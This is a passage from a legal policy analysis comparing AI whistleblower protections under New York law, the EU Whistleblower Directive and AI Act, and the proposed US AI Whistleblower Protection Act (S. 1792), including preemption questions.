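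New York has taken a step in this direction without a new whistleblower law. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's existing whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. The local news site FingerLakes1.com reports in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) that her alert addressed anyone with relevant inside knowledge and named no company. James said that AI's potential did not excuse companies from obeying the law or protecting the public.

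This appeal conflicts with section 740's usual requirement to tell a supervisor first. An employee who goes straight to the portal might have no protection if their employer later identifies them, unless an exception applies. New York could remove the conflict by dropping the requirement for portal reports, and could do so for every industry.

The alert also invites reports of unsafe practices, which the office may not always be able to act on. The powers described in the alert are for enforcing laws, such as those on data security, fraud, hacking and, from January, AI transparency. The office's lawyers could receive a report of a danger that breaks no law and have no obvious way to stop it.

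A portal doesn't provide technical expertise either. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles disagreements among its technical staff. A three-person panel reviews the concern, ideally with members who understand the technical issue and work outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can speak for an employee who wants to remain anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a government-run AI project because it obliges someone to resolve the disagreement. A state office could convene such panels for reports from private companies, if it could find experts who don't depend on those companies for work.

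### The European Union's combination

The EU's general law, the Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019), sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as financial services, product safety and transport safety. Member states must implement a directive through their own laws, so a worker in Paris relies on French law and a worker in Dublin on Irish law.

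The EU's list of areas is exhaustive, but each country may protect reports about other matters, according to a note by the Council of the European Union on the final compromise. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, for example, is a general law that covers reports of dangers to any individual's health or safety.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. Its current text (European Union, 2024) protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who learned of a breach in a job they have since left.

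It also gives them stronger rights than most American workers have:

- Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.
- Workers may go straight to the authorities.
- If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must prove otherwise.
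- Workers may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- Retaliation includes canceling a supplier's contract, and the protection extends to companies connected with the person who reported.

The last of these would help an evaluation firm that lost its contract because one of its staff reported a developer. Section 4712 and SB 53 give the firm no comparable protection.

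The directive did not originally list AI. The EU added it through Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence that applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* shows. AI workers therefore have the same protections as people who report unsafe trains or financial crime.

In late November 2025, the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the act, opened a channel for these reports. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among the people who may use it. They can write in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions and check on progress while remaining anonymous.

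This channel opened eight months before Article 87 came into force. Legal protection against retaliation began on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative advised that insiders might be protected before then if the conduct they reported also broke another EU law that the directive covers.

Six days before that date, a package of amendments to the AI Act took effect. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 87 and its starting date unchanged, but postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Employees can't report breaches of those rules until the rules apply.

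| Date | What changed | Effect on an AI worker in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models began | The worker could see breaches, but Article 87 did not yet protect reports of them |
| Late November 2025 | The AI Office opened its reporting tool | The worker could report anonymously, still without Article 87 |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 87 took effect | The worker gained protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act |
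| December 2, 2026 | A ban began on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | The worker can report breaches of the ban |
| December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems begin | Until then, the worker has no breach of these duties to report |

The AI Office can do more with a report than California's attorney general can. It gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For many AI systems built on a company's own model, the July amendments let it inspect premises, question staff and order access to the system. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff that month, according to Stan (2026) in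 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The amendments promise the office "adequate resources" without giving a number.

### The fired researcher in Europe

Suppose the researcher who found that a model could help make a biological weapon was based in Paris and reported the finding to the AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing the model without safeguards would probably break that rule, so the researcher would be reporting a violation and not just a danger.

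The company might object that it had not released the model yet. The act, in the copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The researcher has a good reply, because the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, and the company had planned a release. That reply is much weaker if the company plans to use the model only internally. Insiders would then be the only people who knew of the danger, and they might have no legal breach to report.

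The European design also gives little protection to workers who report dangers that break no rule. If the model were too small to count as a systemic risk, the AI Act would mostly require documentation and a copyright policy. A researcher in Dublin could rely on Ireland's danger standard, but one in a country that had adopted only the directive's minimum could not.

Most employees of American AI companies would gain even less. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but European employment law would not normally cover a job in California. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of federal, state or local law, so it would not cover a report that the company had broken only the AI Act.

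California does not need to copy Article 87, because section 1102.5 already covers every new AI rule the state adopts. It could learn more from how the directive treats contractors and evaluation firms, and from a reporting channel inside an agency with the power to examine the model.

| Change | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves | What employers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a danger standard to general law | Serious dangers that break no law, in any industry | Contractors, if the law covers only employees; officials may lack power to act | Follow no new procedures, but face a wider range of claims in every industry |
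| Give AI companies safety duties | Skipped tests, hidden incidents and other breaches that any employee notices | Dangers that no duty covers; companies below the thresholds | Publish frameworks, report incidents and keep their promises (AI companies only) |
| Extend general law to contractors | Testers who are not the developer's employees | Evaluation firms that lose a contract or access, unless the law protects firms too | Avoid retaliating against outside workers; possibly open reporting channels to them |
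| Create an expert, confidential channel | Warnings that reach nobody able to assess them | Retaliation, if the employer identifies the worker and no other law applies | Little, until officials ask for information |
| Combine these as the EU does, without a danger standard | Breaches of the AI Act, including those that contractors report | Dangers that break no rule, except where national law covers them; most staff outside the EU | Run internal channels if they have 50 or more workers, disprove retaliation and obey the AI Act |

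## What would a federal AI whistleblower law change?

The European Union sets a minimum level of whistleblower protection for every member state. Congress has set none for AI workers, so a researcher in Chicago has strong rights while one in Austin has almost none. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would give both the same federal claim. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on May 15, 2025, led by Chuck Grassley, who had helped write the whistleblower provision in Sarbanes-Oxley. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460, according to a press release that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

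Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in June 2025. In a letter quoted by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, they argued that technology workers' most useful disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal." As of May 21, 2026, the tracking site Bill Sponsor listed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions a year earlier. Its wording still matters because Grassley has tried to attach similar text to a larger bill.

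### Who and what the bill covers

S. 1792 would reach far beyond AI companies, and in this respect it resembles Sarbanes-Oxley. The U.S. Senate text defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, with no minimum revenue or computing power. A nurse could use the law to report a hospital for ignoring strokes that its diagnostic software misses.

The law would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment," so a company that canceled a former researcher's shares for warning a regulator would probably violate it.

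A worker could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology that is close to the state of the art

The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. There is no minimum number of casualties.

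The definition of AI is broad, but part of it excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A company might use that exclusion to fight a claim about an AI assistant inside an office program. The worker could reply that another part of the definition covers machine learning techniques and has no such exclusion.

Workers may report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to address the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They don't have to tell the employer first, which New York law normally requires. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR.

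S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so workers who reveal trade secrets in a report might not be protected. Existing federal law gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets to report a suspected violation of law, but it is unclear whether a failure to respond to a danger would count as one just because the bill labels it an "AI violation."

### How a worker would get relief

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would be the same as in AIR21, the aviation law, and much like California's.

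Workers could lose their right to sue under the bill long before its six-year time limit runs out. Gitau and colleagues, in their July 2026 analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, list that limit among the bill's strengths, but it applies only to going to court. A worker must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline for that step. Instead it adopts the aviation law's procedures, which give workers 90 days. A judge could easily conclude that someone who waited 100 days had lost the right to complain and therefore to sue. Late filing defeated many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims, and Congress could prevent the same problem here by writing a longer deadline into the bill.

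A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to take these rights away. It also could not use one to force the worker into arbitration first, which SB 53 does not prevent.

It is less certain that "back pay" would include shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If such an engineer were out of work for a year and a court counted only the cash, double back pay would come to between $479,000 and $624,000, roughly the full year's pay. If the shares tripled in value before the case ended, the lost year's pay would be worth between $1.05 million and $1.19 million, and double back pay would cover only 40% to 60% of it. The engineer could claim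 the rest as compensatory damages, but courts have often treated lost equity as speculative. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity explicitly.

They also want judges to be able to protect a worker's job while a case continues. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can already order an employer to reinstate a worker before any hearing if its investigators find reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. But investigators seldom rule for workers, so a right to ask a judge for the same order would be a real improvement.

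### What counts as a failure to respond

In every state, including Texas, S. 1792 would probably protect the safety researcher fired for telling a state attorney general about the biological weapons risk. The danger is grave, and managers who kept the release date after seeing the test results arguably failed to respond to it.

The company could object that the researcher went to a state official. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies, but S. 1792 says "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying "federal," which could cover a state attorney general's office because it enforces the law. Gitau and colleagues would remove the doubt by naming state attorneys general and regulators.

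They object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond," which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The law that protects federal employees requires only a substantial and specific danger. They argue that under S. 1792 a worker would have to establish both the danger and that the employer responded inadequately, while the employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defense. Courts might need years to decide what "appropriately" means.

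This somewhat overstates the problem. The researcher must reasonably believe that the response was inadequate but doesn't have to prove it. If the researcher had watched testers evade the company's new filter in minutes, the filter would be a poor defense.

The wording is a bigger problem for early warnings. Suppose the researcher tells a manager about the test result in the morning and the manager fires them that afternoon. When the researcher spoke, the company had not yet failed to respond to anything. The researcher could argue that planning the release without adequate tests was itself a failure, but a judge might disagree. The bill could give less protection to an employee who reports a danger immediately than to one who waits for managers to ignore it.

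*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes the bill as protecting people who disclose "failures to respond to substantial dangers." The focus on the failure to respond, rather than on the danger alone, is probably deliberate, and there is a sensible reason for it. AI companies search for dangerous capabilities on purpose, and finding one isn't misconduct. If every alarming test report were a protected disclosure, a company might need clear and convincing evidence to dismiss almost anyone on its testing staff.

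New York's general law instead requires that an activity, policy or practice of the employer pose the danger. Congress could borrow that wording, which would cover a planned release from the moment the researcher objected, but not every routine test result.

| Change to the researcher's case | Likely result under S. 1792 |
|---|---|
| Managers saw the results and kept the release date | Protected |
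| The researcher warned a manager and lost the job the same day | Uncertain, because the company had not yet had time to respond |
| The company added safeguards that the researcher considered useless | Protected if that belief was reasonable |
| The researcher was an independent contractor, or worked on transcription software | Same as for a safety employee |
| The model threatened 40 people, not hundreds | Protected, if the danger was specific enough |
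| The researcher told only a journalist | No protection |
| The employer was a biotechnology laboratory selling instructions that involved no AI | No protection |

The last row shows that the biologist's problem would remain. S. 1792 would remove many of the arbitrary distinctions in SB 53, but it would still protect a scientist who reported an equally deadly danger only if that danger involved AI.

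### Reports that a company broke a state AI law

S. 1792 covers violations of federal law but not state law. Gitau and colleagues point out that states have so far written most of the rules for AI companies, so an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the breach also involved a failure to respond to a danger. They would add violations of state AI laws, though they admit this would complicate the statute. The Labor Department and federal judges would have to interpret each state's rules.

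For many workers the omission would make little difference. An engineer in San Francisco who reports that the company skipped a promised safety test can use section 1102.5, California's general law. But if the engineer worked for the same company in Austin, California's Labor Code would not normally cover the job, and Texas has no whistleblower statute for private employees. California law would still require the company to run the test, but the engineer could not safely report that it hadn't.

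### Outside evaluators and other gaps

S. 1792 is better for freelancers than for staff at outside testing organizations. As Gitau and colleagues point out, some evaluators work with a developer without pay, so the developer is not their employer under the bill.

These evaluators would have some protection, because their own organization is an employer and the bill does not require the reported danger to come from the worker's employer. If an evaluator told a federal agency about a developer's dangerous model and the testing organization fired the evaluator to please the developer, the evaluator would seem to have a claim against the organization. But the developer could legally cut off the organization's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting any person or organization with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on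 retaliation to any entity whose contract gives it influence over the protected party's work.

S. 1792 contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. That would deter retaliation far better than California's $10,000, but it would give companies another reason to fight the bill. Gitau and colleagues also suggest prison terms for managers who knowingly retaliate.

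Some of their other suggestions could help workers outside AI just as much. Many AI researchers hold work visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues would let a worker who makes a credible showing of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. They would also have courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California's SB 497 does.

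Their proposal on secrecy agreements follows a rule the SEC already enforces. S. 1792 stops a contract from defeating a worker's claim, but a worker who believes a nondisclosure agreement is binding may never make a report. The SEC's rule forbids companies to impede reports, including through such agreements, even if nobody can show that an agreement silenced a particular person.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

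Congress passes a defense authorization bill almost every year, so senators often try to attach other proposals to it. On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted AI whistleblower protections as amendment 6115 to the Senate's version, S. 4784. According to the Congressional Record, the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table," meaning the Senate could consider it later. Senators submitted more than 500 amendments to the bill that day, so the filing alone was a weak sign of support.

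Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment "nearly identical" to S. 1792 but wrote that it went further by protecting contractors as well as employees. S. 1792 already protects current and former independent contractors, as three of the same writers had noted in the July analysis. The amendment would therefore expand protection for contractors only if it covered people S. 1792 misses, such as the employees of an outside testing firm.

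The House's defense bill proposed a different measure, a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, with some provision for protected disclosures (Mondaq, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026). The program would not have covered a researcher at an AI company whose work had nothing to do with the military.

The negotiated version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, 2026. It includes a water projects act and a forestry act, so a provision did not have to concern defense to be included. Whether the bill still includes the Grassley–Coons protections is unconfirmed.

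### Broader federal AI bills

S. 1792 would protect workers without giving AI companies any new safety duties. A more ambitious discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would do both. Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of S. 1792, wrote the draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It includes a section called "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers" and others on transparency and independent audits.

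Developers would have to report incidents to federal regulators and could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hiding an incident for 30 days could cost up to $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. An employee who reported the concealment would be reporting a violation of federal law, which is easier to show than a danger.

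Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and say the Great American AI Act follows good whistleblower practice only "to an extent." They say all the proposals include a reasonable-belief standard, protect both internal and external reports, and limit forced arbitration.

In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* discussed it in December along with two other proposals, SAFE AI and MONITOR.

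Bills like these could help some whistleblowers even without a retaliation section. If federal law required an audit and a company falsified it, section 1102.5 would protect a California employee who reported the falsification, because it covers violations of federal law, but an employee in Texas would have no comparable state statute. A retaliation section would matter most in states with weak general laws.

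A Senate draft could do more to protect workers who report dangers that break no current law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If releasing a model that helps make biological weapons breached that duty, a researcher would have a violation to report, and officials could stop the release. The draft would also override state AI laws.

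### What preemption could take away

S. 1792 has no clause that displaces (preempts) state whistleblower laws and no savings clause that preserves them. Courts would probably still allow state claims, as the Supreme Court did in Vera English's case against General Electric.

The draft Great American AI Act would displace some state laws for three years. Tech Policy Press reports that it targets state laws "specifically regulating AI model development," including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and could keep enforcing generally applicable laws, such as those on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

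Section 1102.5 should survive as a general law because it applies to employers of every kind. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is at greater risk. A company would argue that the chapter is part of a law on AI model development and applies only to companies that train very large models. A fired employee would answer that it regulates how employers treat their staff, not how they build models. Both arguments are plausible. If the company won and the federal act offered no substitute, the California researcher who reported a danger that broke no law would have no claim under a whistleblower statute, as was the case before SB 53.

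The New York researcher would be safer, because the state protects reports of danger through its general Labor Law, which would stay in force if the RAISE Act were displaced. The legislature's decision to delete the act's AI-specific whistleblower section looked like a loss for AI workers at the time, but it could turn out to have protected them.

Preemption could also weaken general whistleblower laws, such as section 1102.5, without changing their wording. If federal law displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, an accountant who reported a skipped test might no longer be reporting a breach of any law. Section 1102.5 would still protect the accountant if the federal act imposed an equivalent duty, because the section also covers breaches of federal law.

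| State protection | Likely effect of the draft's three-year preemption |
|---|---|
| SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger | Uncertain; depends on whether a court treats it as a law on AI development |
| California's section 1102.5 | Survives, but workers may have fewer state violations to report |
| New York's section 740 | Survives, including its protection for reports of danger |
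| Illinois's general Whistleblower Act | Survives, including its protection for reports of danger |
| The anonymous channels that California and Illinois require of large developers | Uncertain, for the same reason as SB 53's danger provision |

During the three-year ban, California might be unable to extend SB 53 to contractors. It could still add a danger standard to section 1102.5, because the ban would not cover a law that applies to every industry. A legislator who expects Congress to override state AI laws therefore has a practical reason to put whistleblower protection in general law.

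### National rules and the proposed trade

One good reason for national rules is that companies train models in one state, test them in another and sell them everywhere, and a dangerous release threatens people in every state. A researcher who moves from New York to Texas shouldn't lose the right to warn the government. Federal officials are also better placed than most state offices to handle classified information about weapons.

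Workers would benefit from a federal minimum that left stronger state rights in place, but companies that want a single set of rules need Congress to override state laws. Their case is stronger for safety reports and audits than for retaliation. States might demand different documents or tests, but a company that doesn't punish people for reporting dangers can usually comply with several retaliation bans at once.

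Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups had already refused to give up state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection.

S. 1792 would protect most AI workers from retaliation better than SB 53's whistleblower chapter does, because it covers contractors, has no casualty threshold and offers double back pay. But the trade would remove state safety duties whose breach workers can now report, and S. 1792 doesn't replace those duties. For at least the first 180 days of each case, workers would also depend more on a Labor Department that may soon have fewer investigators.

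Congress also doesn't need to make this trade, because it could pass S. 1792 without displacing any state law. If it wanted national rules for AI development as well, it could add a savings clause that kept every state whistleblower law in force, including those written for AI. The researcher in Austin would gain a federal claim without the researcher in San Francisco losing the protection of SB 53.
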